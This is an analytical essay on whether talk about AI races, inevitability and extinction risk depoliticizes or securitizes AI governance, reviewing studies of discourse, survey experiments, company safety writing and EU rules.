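For *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) read 31 public English-language texts about AI by executives, computer scientists, investors, economists and journalists. Most were from the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They attribute 13 to enthusiasts, 10 to "catastrophists" and 5 to critics, and say that the other 3 present several views. They discuss four themes (human nature, agency, economics and time) and argue that each leaves less room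 for democratic choice.

Many of the texts compare AI to human intelligence. Bill Gates expected a machine that could do everything a human brain can, without practical limits on its memory or speed. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues worry that such comparisons encourage organisations to replace human judgement with a machine's, leaving it unclear who is responsible for mistakes. Enthusiasts also say that AI will save humanity as a whole, and catastrophists that it will endanger humanity as a whole, which hides that some groups will gain and others will lose.

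Like the Marxian critique of the open letter, Garibay-Petersen and colleagues object that talk of AI slipping out of control hides the people who develop it. Such talk also makes everyone else seem able only to react. On economics, enthusiasts treat unregulated competition as the natural way to develop AI, while catastrophists want regulation, but mainly against existential threats, so neither camp pays much attention to how AI affects the distribution of work and income.

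The texts describe change as fast and heading in one direction. Sam Altman predicted that AI able to match people at any intellectual task could arrive in four or five years. If salvation or disaster is that close, parliaments seem too slow, and the people who already run the AI companies seem best placed to act.

This is useful evidence of how some influential people talked about AI, but not of how common such talk was, because the paper covers prominent texts chosen to represent different positions and doesn't report how often each theme appears. It also doesn't study readers, who may respond to the claim that AI will transform the world in four years by giving up on politics or by joining a protest. The paper says that AI has become thoroughly politicized since ChatGPT, so its material shows people recasting a choice but doesn't show that public contest or accountability fell as a result.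 Hay and Smith (2005) noted a similar gap in research on globalization, where scholars often called for systematic analysis of what policymakers say but had done little of it.

Some of the technical arguments are also out of date. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues cite GPT-4's trouble with arithmetic and unfamiliar programming problems as evidence that the forecasts were overconfident, but later models do far better at both. The forecasts may still be wrong. If an alarming one is right, though, voters need to hear it, and the person who makes it hasn't depoliticized the issue.

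### "If we do not build it, others will"

The best-known claim of inevitability in AI has the same structure as Labour's argument. Competition is the force, stopping is not an alternative, and the duty is to win. The argument needs several premises:

1. A rival will build very capable AI whatever we do.
2. It would be much worse if the rival got there first.
3. No agreement could hold the rival back.
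4. The rules under discussion would slow us down enough to lose.

In a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) supports some of these claims. He describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, restrained only by money and physical limits. He sees little sign of an arms control agreement between the United States and China. Anthropic no longer promises to pause unless it has a significant lead, which suggests that the pressure between companies is real. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment and a report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

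Other writers doubt that China is racing towards the same goal. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), concludes that "US-associated actors" have constructed and promoted almost all of the story about a race with China to superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies spreading the story through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so the two sources are not independent. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) agrees that officials and companies use the idea of an arms race to resist regulation, especially in the United States, but finds that this happens in China too. The story could still be true even if the people who promote it profit from it.

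The word "others" also means different things to different speakers. OpenAI's rivals include Anthropic and Google, but a federal law would bind all three. *The three main doctrines* quotes an argument that the race is mainly between American companies. If so, the race is a reason for a common rule, just as fishing boats need a quota when each would gain by catching more. Only foreign rivals give the US government a reason not to regulate, and the strength of that reason depends on the rule. A requirement to report serious incidents would hardly threaten a company's lead, but a two-year halt might. Senator Ted Cruz did not distinguish between such rules when he said in 2025 that America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by imposing "European-style regulations".

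As with globalization, people can use the AI race to justify policies they already wanted for other reasons. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, gives examples. Technology lobbyists and fossil fuel companies supported faster energy permits in the name of American leadership in innovation. Google was preparing to argue that breaking it up would harm national security. The Biden administration presented a public AI research programme, originally a counterweight to the industry's concentrated power, as a project for national competitiveness.

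The argument that a race is inevitable may also help to start one. Suppose our country and a rival face the same choice, to race or go slowly. The table gives made-up values for how good each outcome would be for us.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We go slowly | 3 | 0 |
| We race | 2 | 1 |

Racing alone brings power but also a hurried and less safe system, so it is worth 2 to a country, compared with 3 if both sides go slowly. A country gets 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. If p is the chance that the rival races, going slowly is worth 3(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 2(1 − p) + p, or 2 − p, so racing is the better choice only if p is more than one half. A government that puts the chance at 40% should go slowly, since 1.8 is more than 1.6. If speeches about the rival's ambitions raise its estimate to 60%, it should race, since 1.4 is more than 1.2.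 The rival sees this and races too. Both countries end up with 1 instead of 3, and each can say that it was right about the other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, even if it isn't racing now.

But if racing alone were worth 4, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the speeches would make no difference. Much of the dispute is therefore about what the winner gets. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, the Trump administration's action plan treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor, which would justify a high payoff. The payoff should be lower if the lead keeps changing, or if the winner can't control what it has built.

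Low expectations can discourage more ordinary proposals too. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European policymakers, researchers and other experts in 2024. They thought that greater citizen participation in governing AI was desirable but less likely to happen. If officials who could set up citizens' panels expect that nobody will, they have little reason to propose one. The survey can't show that this happened, and the experts' pessimism may have been accurate. Only 22 of the 203 invited experts answered the first round.

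### Who says it cannot be stopped

Garibay-Petersen and colleagues say that catastrophists and enthusiasts both reduce the future to one in which AI takes over. Some of these groups' own texts do not fit this description well. In a 2023 Time magazine article whose title called for shutting AI development down, Yudkowsky wrote, "If we go ahead on this everyone will die". The "if" shows that he thought people still had a choice, as did the signatories of the open letter asking for a six-month pause. *Please don't win the AI race*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, argues against the contest that President Trump has promised America will win. Amodei's call in September 2026 to pace the frontier also makes sense only if companies and governments can control the speed of AI development.

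Opponents of regulation invoke the AI race more often than the safety field does. Transformer reports that the investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety rules, called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". So when critics blame the safety field for the idea that nobody can stop AI, they are often blaming it for an argument its opponents make.

Some safety writing makes progress sound automatic. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* criticizes *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which an explosion of machine intelligence leads inexorably to one of two endings, an AI takeover or, after a slowdown, a safe and marvellous future. Having two endings means that somebody still has a choice, but in the story a small committee of company leaders and officials makes it. Safety-minded developers also use a version of the race argument when they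 say that a careful company has to stay at the frontier because a careless one would otherwise take its place.

Companies don't always stick to one position. The AI Now Institute notes that Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", and within fifteen months was lobbying against a minor safety provision. In 2024 eight Democratic members of Congress warned that SB 1047, a California bill on the most advanced models, could harm the state's innovation economy, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. That argument may have contributed to the veto, but it didn't stop legislators from passing SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later.

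When Cruz says that regulation would help China win, he is making a political argument that other senators can answer. His argument would depoliticize the issue only if it persuaded people that the government had no choice. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing the race argument to only some survey respondents, then asking all of them whether they support regulation and whether they think voters and governments could slow AI down if they wanted to. Lower support among those who saw the argument would show only that it had changed some minds about policy. If more of them said that nothing could slow AI down, that would be evidence of preference-shaping.

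### Humanity as one subject

Talk about humanity can also hide a choice by suggesting that everybody is on the same side. In *Apocalypse Forever?* (2010), Swyngedouw argued that warnings of climate catastrophe present humanity as a single threatened people and carbon dioxide as the enemy. Campaigners can then ask existing leaders to act, without anyone having to fight a coal company or a landlord.

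Garibay-Petersen and colleagues make almost the same objection to talk about AI and humanity. People organise politically when they see themselves as a group with something to win or lose, and they are less likely to organise if they hear that everyone has the same interest. Suppose an illustrator loses work to an image generator trained on her drawings. She and the company that trained it both belong to humanity, but that doesn't help her negotiate with the company. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* adds that governments set up task forces on hypothetical future systems while relying on increasingly inadequate laws to protect workers from present ones.

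The phrase "aligned with human values" also treats humanity as having one interest when people disagree, for example about whether a model should help a sixteen-year-old leave her parents' religion. The phrase does less harm when researchers use it to mean that a model can reliably follow any values at all, because people on either side could use a method for achieving that.

Nearly everyone shares an interest in staying alive, so someone who warns of a disaster that could kill everybody is right to say that it threatens humanity. But preventing it would burden some people more than others. Suppose that delaying a technology for ten years would cut the chance of catastrophe from 3% to 2% and also delay a cure for a fatal disease. A healthy twenty-year-old might gladly wait, while a seventy-year-old with the disease might not, although both want to survive.

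An appeal to a common interest doesn't have to conceal such conflicts. Everyone needs the ozone layer, but the governments that negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987 argued over who should give up the chemicals that were destroying it, and how soon. Developing countries won ten extra years to comply and, in 1990, a fund paid for by richer countries to help them with the cost.

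## Extinction risk as an emergency: depoliticization or securitization

People who warn that AI could kill everyone usually want somebody to act soon, which is almost the opposite of claiming that nobody can stop it. Political scientists have a separate theory for such warnings, called securitization. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the main text of the Copenhagen School, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde define securitization as presenting an issue as an existential threat that justifies measures outside normal political procedure.

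### From ordinary politics to emergency

In the 1990s many scholars wanted to treat poverty, human rights and the environment as security issues. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, the Copenhagen School worried that calling something a security issue puts the state in charge and encourages it to act outside the law, with results nobody can control. Buzan and colleagues therefore kept the traditional meaning of security as survival, and studied how people convince others that something threatens it.

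Securitization theory places issues on a spectrum from non-politicized to politicized to securitized. Governments don't deal with a non-politicized issue, and the public hardly discusses it. When an issue is politicized, governments make decisions and spend money on it under the usual rules of public policy, and people can argue about it. Once an issue is securitized, leaders can go "beyond the established rules of the game". Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, but governments manage roads through ordinary policy. After September 2001, many governments cited terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

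Securitization begins when someone with authority, the securitizing actor, declares that something with a legitimate claim to survive, the referent object, faces an existential threat. This declaration is a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as when a couple marry by saying "I do". An audience must accept the claim before the issue is securitized and emergency measures become possible. If the audience rejects it, the actor has made only a "securitizing move".

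England's first Covid lockdown had all of these elements. On 26 March 2020 the government used an urgent procedure to make it an offence to leave home without a reasonable excuse, and the House of Commons did not vote on the regulations until May. It was true both that the virus was dangerous and that Parliament lost some control. Similarly, showing that somebody has securitized AI doesn't show that AI is safe.

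The audience is the weakest part of securitization theory. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, complain that the original test was whether a claim gained enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible, but that there was no way to measure resonance. They also distinguish an audience's moral support from a formal mandate, such as a vote in a legislature. According to a study they cite, Tony Blair failed to win over the public before the 2003 invasion of Iraq but got Parliament's agreement. They advise researchers to look for the "enabling audience", the one that gives somebody the power to act.

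### Nothing to decide, or no time to decide

Depoliticization and securitization both take an issue out of ordinary politics, but in opposite directions. A politician who depoliticizes an issue claims that there is nothing to decide, or nothing for politicians to decide, and people may stop noticing it. Securitizing an issue means claiming that it requires a huge decision too urgent to make in the usual way, and the issue may then dominate public discussion.

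Depoliticization and securitization also often move power in opposite directions. For example, the law that gave the Bank of England control of interest rates also lets ministers take that control back in an emergency.

Depoliticization and securitization can both shrink debate. Someone who wants a different policy may be told under depoliticization that the question is for experts, and under securitization that arguing about it will lead to deaths. Securitization can therefore meet the third condition of depoliticization, a fall in contest or accountability. It is less clear that it meets the second, because Buzan and colleagues allowed that people might present a securitized issue either as above politics or as "a special kind of politics".

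Gad and Petersen (2011), in *Concepts of politics in securitization studies*, trace such confusions to different ideas of politics. If politics is a sphere with its own procedures, declaring an emergency takes an issue out of it. If politics is the activity of arguing about what things mean and what to do next, declaring an emergency is a political act. According to Sundaram (2021), in *Review*, the political scientist Andrew Neal thinks the view of security as "anti-politics" belongs to the 1990s, and that security has since become a normal part of what professional politicians do.

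### Two statements

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, but Meta's leaders didn't sign.

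The signatories had scientific and commercial authority, but most held no public office. They named humanity as the referent object and extinction as the threat, but proposed no emergency measures. Calling extinction risk a global priority implies that governments should give it money and attention, which is what Buzan and colleagues meant by a politicized issue. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war hints at emergency measures, because governments have responded to both with secrecy or special powers. But Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, spoke of guardrails, institutions and international cooperation, and also wanted governments to deal with immediate risks such as misinformation.

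The Future of Life Institute went further on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), with a statement whose signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists supporters as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports over 50,000 signatories.

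A ban would be extraordinary in the everyday sense, but legislatures could pass it through ordinary procedures. The demand for public buy-in also fits the theory badly, since people who think there is no time for consultation don't usually require it. The scientific condition limits voters' say, because even if most of them wanted superintelligence, the ban would stay until scientists agreed that it was safe. The statement also leaves open who would decide whether either condition had been met.

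The institute released a poll of Americans in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because someone who rejects unregulated development, or has no opinion, might still want the United States to win a regulated race.

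### Who accepted the warning

The 2023 warning quickly reached powerful people. *Big bang, low bar* describes AI's existential risk as a topic in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the Bletchley summit that November. But according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee thought the apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

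No legislature or head of government seems to have taken exceptional powers because of extinction risk. California and New York passed their frontier AI laws through the normal legislative process, and even under Anthropic's draft federal bill the government would need a judge's order to block a model. The people who warn of extinction have won a good deal of moral support but no emergency mandate, unlike Blair, who got a formal mandate for the Iraq war without the public's moral support.

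Governments talked more about security in 2025 and 2026, including when Britain renamed its institute and the United States redefined its centre's work. But the officials behind these changes mostly wanted to protect their own countries from criminals and foreign rivals, an aim that officials can hold while ignoring the 2023 signatories' call to protect humanity from AI.

The closest thing to an exceptional measure is the White House's request that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold new models from the British institute pending an American review. Congress had not debated the request. If it counts as securitization, its purpose was presumably national control of the technology, since a government worried mainly about extinction would have had good reason to want a second team of testers.

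### The same word in three capitals

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) assume that the European Union, the United States and China have all securitized AI, and ask why their rules still differ so much. They collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They joined phrases such as "high risk" into single terms, then recorded which terms appeared together within a sliding window of 15 terms.

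They scored each pair of terms by normalised pointwise mutual information, which is 0 if two terms appear together only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always appear together. In the European texts, "safety" appears in 1,626 windows and "health" in 975. The published score implies about 7,440 windows in total, so the two words would appear together in about 213 by chance, but they do so in 715.

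ln(715 ÷ 213) ÷ −ln(715 ÷ 7,440) ≈ 0.52

They also measured how many other terms each term connects to and how influential it is, meaning how strongly it connects to well-connected terms.

| | Most connected term | Most influential term | Term closest to "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | High risk (0.367) | Conformity assessment (0.455) | Health (0.517) |
| United States | Risk (0.388) | Education (0.437) | Robustness (0.383) |
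| China | *Anquan*, which means both safety and security (0.286) | Generated content (0.484) | Stability (0.242) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that European officials treat AI as a product to certify, American officials as a system to make reliable, and Chinese officials as a service that must not disturb social order. They call this "structural incommensurability". Diplomats can agree on "AI safety" and then find that their governments are regulating different things.

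The American result rests on very little evidence. If the window moves one term at a time, a word that appears once falls into 15 windows. "Robustness" and "reliability" each fall into exactly 15, so each seems to appear only once in the American texts. By the same calculation, "health" must appear at least 65 times in the European texts. The American texts are also partly out of date, because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

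Guo and Zhang take securitization for granted and don't test whether an audience accepted a threat or which emergency measures followed. Their own word lists give some reason to doubt that securitization occurred. Neither "extinction" nor "existential" is among the twenty terms closest to "safety" in any of the three sets of texts, and conformity assessments and filing requirements are routine administration. They could reply that security also works through routine, as some later securitization scholars believe, but then almost any regulation of a danger would count as securitization. Burnham saw the same problem with depoliticization, which the theory could find everywhere.

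### The charge of crowding out

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, objects less to emergency powers than to the way extinction warnings displace other concerns. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) accepts that long-term risks matter but argues that longtermism draws attention away from both present harms and democratic choice. If people believe superintelligence is certain to arrive, they stop asking which AI systems they want and ask only how to align the one that is coming. This combines the claim that superintelligence is inevitable with the claim that the danger is too urgent for debate.

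Loi and colleagues also object to the way longtermists calculate expected value. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion, and 10^16 people could live in the future if humanity survives. The project would save 10 million lives on average, more than any campaign against biased hiring software could save. Dignity and fairness have no comparable number, so they get lower priority. This result looks neutral because almost everyone opposes extinction, but it depends on a disputed moral theory. Loi and colleagues add that human rights violations could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against a catastrophe. They suspect that longtermists neglect this possibility because it is hard to model, but say this needs research.

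This is a good argument against letting tiny probabilities settle everything, but many extinction warnings don't depend on future generations. About 8 billion people are alive now, so a 1% chance of killing them all means an expected 80 million deaths. Loi and colleagues can still object that the 1% is an opinion, because there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate a frequency, but a government that spends nothing on the danger is also relying on an opinion about the risk.

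They also complain that worrying about distant catastrophe suits AI companies, because it doesn't threaten the companies' business models or investors. This fits the 2023 statement, which executives could sign without giving anything up, but not the 2025 statement, whose signatories want to ban the product that some of these companies are trying to build.

### What people thought after reading the headlines

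Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the crowding-out claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ only in topic.

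As intended, the existential headlines raised participants' belief that AI could cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, concern about those harms should have fallen.

| Belief about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
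| AI can cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI can cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI can cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| They are likely | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| They are likely | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact would be large | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact would be large | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference. It is adjusted here because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study points towards distraction. Its p-value was just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the larger third study didn't reproduce the result. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

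This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people care less about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because participants can rate both dangers highly, while a parliamentary committee has limited time and discussing extinction leaves less of it for issues like hiring software. Researchers could test for this trade-off by asking participants to divide a fixed budget between the two dangers, or by comparing committee agendas and research grants before and after May 2023.

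Biden's executive order on AI suggests that governments can attend to both extinction risk and present harms. It was issued five months after the extinction statement and covered discrimination, privacy and workers as well as dangerous models. Britain's AI institute dropped bias from its work in 2025, but the minister stressed crime and national security when making that change. If anything crowded out bias there, it was probably these ordinary security concerns rather than extinction risk.

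### Opening a closed question

Supporters of extinction warnings can answer that the warnings started a debate. Before 2023, few politicians asked whether companies should build machines more capable than people. The decision was mostly left to the companies, which places the question in the private sphere in Hay's scheme. A public warning that the product might kill everyone politicizes the question by moving it towards government.

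The organisers of the extinction statement said they wanted public discussion of the risk. The statement's preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that such concerns can be difficult to voice and that it hoped to "open up discussion". The announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* hoped to bring the risk further into the Overton window, the range of ideas that people consider respectable. Hendrycks told Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". Bengio made the democratic point more directly in 2025, saying that the public needs a much stronger say in decisions about the future.

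A warning can open one question to debate and leave others closed. In 2023 the executives invited people to discuss how to reduce the risk, but their companies kept building the technology, and they offered no one else a say in whether to continue. The 2025 signatories questioned whether the technology should be built.

Public discussion could also lead to emergency powers, and sometimes perhaps it should. If someone were using a model to help release a dangerous virus, few people would want to wait for a consultation. Legislators can decide in advance how such powers will end. England's lockdown regulations required a review every 21 days and expired after six months. A law that let a minister halt the training of a model could have similar limits and require a vote in Parliament to extend the halt.

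## What studies of governance documents and summit declarations have found

Researchers who suspect that officials and companies depoliticize AI usually look for evidence in what they write. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues studied prominent texts about AI, and Guo and Zhang studied official documents from three governments. Others have studied company websites, EU rules and the declarations from the international summits. Documents are easy to obtain and quotations are easy to check, but two readers can disagree about what a document's writers were doing, so the results depend heavily on the method.

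### How to find a frame

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects a problem, a cause, a judgement and a remedy, and leaves others out. The American communication scholar Robert Entman set out these four functions in 1993. For example, two reporters might cover a town where patients wait months to see a specialist. One writes that the hospital is short of doctors because ministers cut its budget, that this is unfair to people who can't afford private care, and that ministers should restore the money. The other writes that the hospital wastes appointments because its booking system is old, and that the managers should buy software to predict who won't turn up. Both reports may be accurate, but only the first blames politicians, whom readers can vote against.

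Researchers who look for frames in more than a few texts write a codebook, which lists their categories with a rule and examples for each. They decide whether to code sentences, paragraphs or whole documents, then test the rules on a sample and rewrite the ones that caused trouble before coding the rest. Even a category that seems clear, such as "technical remedy", can be hard to apply, for example when coders have to decide whether an audit counts.

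Two people should code some of the same material separately, to check that the results come from the coding rules and not from one reader's opinions. Counting how often they agree isn't enough, because they will sometimes agree by chance. Suppose they look for a depoliticizing frame in 100 sentences. Both find one in 20 sentences, neither finds one in 60, and each finds one in 10 sentences where the other doesn't, so they agree on 80. But each answered yes 30 times, and two people answering yes at random at that rate would agree on about 58 sentences (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieved.

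(0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

This is a mediocre score. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised a similar measure, advised researchers to rely on scores of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from scores between about 0.67 and 0.8.

Critical discourse analysis is more interpretive. Its practitioners assume that language helps some people hold power over others, and they look for how it does so, including through what a writer omits or takes for granted. They may notice that a company has described a duty without saying who must perform it, which a coder with a fixed list of categories could easily miss. But the conclusions depend more on the analyst, and analysts tend to find power relations when they set out to look for them.

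In automated text analysis, a program counts words, sorts documents by topic or, as in Guo and Zhang's study, measures which terms appear near each other. It can cover thousands of documents and gives the same answer every time, but it can easily get a word's meaning in context wrong.

These methods can all identify a frame, but none can show that it reduced open contest or accountability, because that depends on what other people did afterwards.

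### Coding a phrase from Bletchley

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), agreed at the first summit, governments warn of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This phrase and the sentences around it supply most of a frame. The problem is a system that doesn't do what people intend, and the cause is that nobody fully understands what the most capable models can do. The remedies, given a few paragraphs later, are safety testing, evaluation and research. The governments judge the possible harm to be serious or even catastrophic, but they don't blame anybody for it.

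A reasonable rule would be to code a frame as depoliticizing if the writer presents a choice on which people's interests conflict as a technical matter, a common interest or a necessity, and doesn't mention in the same paragraph who might lose or disagree. The phrase seems to qualify under this rule. An employer who buys a model to assess job applicants may intend something quite different from what the applicants would want, but "human intent" makes it sound as if they all want the same thing.

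A second coder could fairly object that the Bletchley phrase hides no conflict, because the governments were writing about accidents, which nobody intends. The codebook would then need another rule, perhaps to code "human intent" as depoliticizing only where the writer is discussing what AI should be used for, which would exclude the Bletchley phrase.

Other parts of the same declaration are easier to code. The governments' statement that these models' capabilities are "hard to predict" isn't depoliticizing, even though it sounds technical, because it is a factual claim and contains no choice. Their statement that AI should be safe "for the good of all" is depoliticizing, since some people will gain more from AI than others and the paragraph mentions no losers. Saying that frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety is closer to politicization, because it identifies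 a group that can be held to that responsibility.

### Experts and companies

Experts were competing to define AI's dangers before chatbots were widely used. Hendrik Schopmans's *From Coded Bias to Existential Threat* (2022) examines how experts frame AI governance, and its title names two of the problems they proposed. Someone who starts from coded bias, meaning discrimination built into software, will probably blame the data or the institution using the software and recommend an audit or a ban, while someone who starts from existential threat will probably blame a lack of control over very capable systems and recommend alignment research.

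The problem a document addresses doesn't determine how political its remedy is. An engineer can treat bias as an error rate to reduce, while the people who asked for a ban on superintelligence in 2025 wanted governments to stop some very rich companies from building it. Researchers therefore need to code the problem and the remedy separately. If they coded every mention of extinction as depoliticizing, they would be assuming what they wanted to find out.

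De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, used critical discourse analysis to study how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write about safety. They searched each company's website for seven words (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation) and collected the top 25 results from each, finishing in July 2025. The 75 documents comprised 38 updates about policies and committees, 28 opinion or interpretive pieces, and 9 help pages or research. De and Lima developed the codes by separately coding small batches of documents and discussing them, and De then coded the full set. They describe these discussions but report no agreement score, so it is hard to know whether another team would have reached the same conclusions.

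Their most useful finding is that the companies write readily about responsibility, meaning duties to take care in future, but are much vaguer about accountability, meaning who must answer for harm that a model has already caused. The companies share responsibility among themselves, users, governments and civil society. Google, for instance, advised governments to change liability law only after thorough research had established that existing law had failed, because a bad rule might "stifle innovation, or even reduce safety". If a chatbot gives somebody dangerous medical advice, these documents explain how the company tests its models and how a user can report the answer, but not who should pay.

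OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is normally owed to particular people, such as a company's shareholders or a trustee's beneficiaries, who can sue if it is breached. Humanity can't sue OpenAI, so nobody in particular can enforce this duty, even though the phrase sounds like a promise of strict accountability.

De and colleagues also found that the companies claim authority by citing their expertise, and invite others to take part on terms the companies set. OpenAI wrote that everyone affected by AI "should have a significant say" in how it develops, and that releasing products gradually had brought more people into the conversation. In this arrangement, people get their say after the company has decided to release a product.

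Some of the evidence can be read in other ways. Anthropic compared the evaluation of AI models to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests for new aircraft. De and colleagues think such comparisons help legitimize AI companies' authority. But a public regulator must certify a new aircraft before airlines can carry passengers in it, so a legislator could use the same comparison to argue for licensing AI.

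Google wrote that some uses of AI could change society so much that leaving the standards to companies "would be undemocratic". De and colleagues argue that by treating these cases as exceptions, Google strengthened its claim to govern everything else. They may be right, but if a company asserts its authority both by claiming a decision and by giving one up, it's hard to see what it could write that would count against the theory. A coder using the rule above would mark Google's sentence as politicizing.

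The search terms also partly determined the result. Three of the seven were responsibility, accountability and mitigation, so it isn't surprising that the documents dealt with those subjects. De and colleagues say that their readings can't be generalized, and that they studied what three companies publish, not what people inside them do. Anthropic, one of the three, has since asked for outside limits more directly, in its draft federal bill and in Amodei's call to pace the frontier.

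### European rules and national strategies

De and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cornelia Evers that compared how large technology companies and the European Commission discuss ethical AI. The study found that both often prioritized narrow technical fixes, such as correcting biased data, over questions of power.

Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, make a stronger claim about the EU. They compared the ethics guidelines an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019, the AI Act of 2024, and the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models of 2025. To identify "sociotechnical imaginaries", shared visions of a desirable future that people expect science and technology to bring about, they coded each document on eight points, including the future it promises, whom it makes responsible, and whether it treats AI as a problem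 or a solution.

They focus on the phrase "human-centric", which the Act uses without defining. They ask whether the humans at the centre are people like Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk or the poorly paid workers who label data. They call the phrase "political bullshit" and argue that writing as though there were no trade-offs between AI companies and everybody else "depoliticises AI". Critics make the same objection to talk of humanity as one subject.

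Oleart and Flores Moleón's best evidence comes from the code of practice. Companies that sign it must decide how much risk from their models is acceptable (their "systemic risk acceptance criteria") and document how they meet those criteria. The EU's AI Office oversees the process. They argue that this makes trust in AI depend more on a company's paperwork than on public debate. The expert group had been more open in 2019, when it gave citizens and civil society a part in governing AI, asked about environmental effects, and warned that no ethics code could replace ethical reasoning.

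It's harder to accept Oleart and Flores Moleón's conclusion that the three documents form a single trajectory towards bureaucracy. They acknowledge that the documents aren't equivalent. Ethics guidelines, a statute and a compliance manual have different purposes, and a manual would be technical whatever its writers thought about democracy. The paper supports its findings with quotations but doesn't report how many passages received each code or how well separate coders agreed.

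They also overstate what the Act leaves out. They write that it never acknowledges the environmental impact of AI, but one of its annexes requires providers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption. They find it telling that the Act doesn't name the big technology companies, although statutes usually regulate categories such as "providers". The Act also favours one side in some conflicts. For example, it bans employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, which clearly favours workers over employers.

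How political the 2019 guidelines appear depends on what they are compared with. Oleart and Flores Moleón treat them as the most political of the three documents they examine. They also cite Carlsson and Rönnblom (2022), who connected the same guidelines with a shift in EU policy away from politics and towards ethics. Both readings can be correct, because the guidelines can be less political than earlier policies and more political than the later manual.

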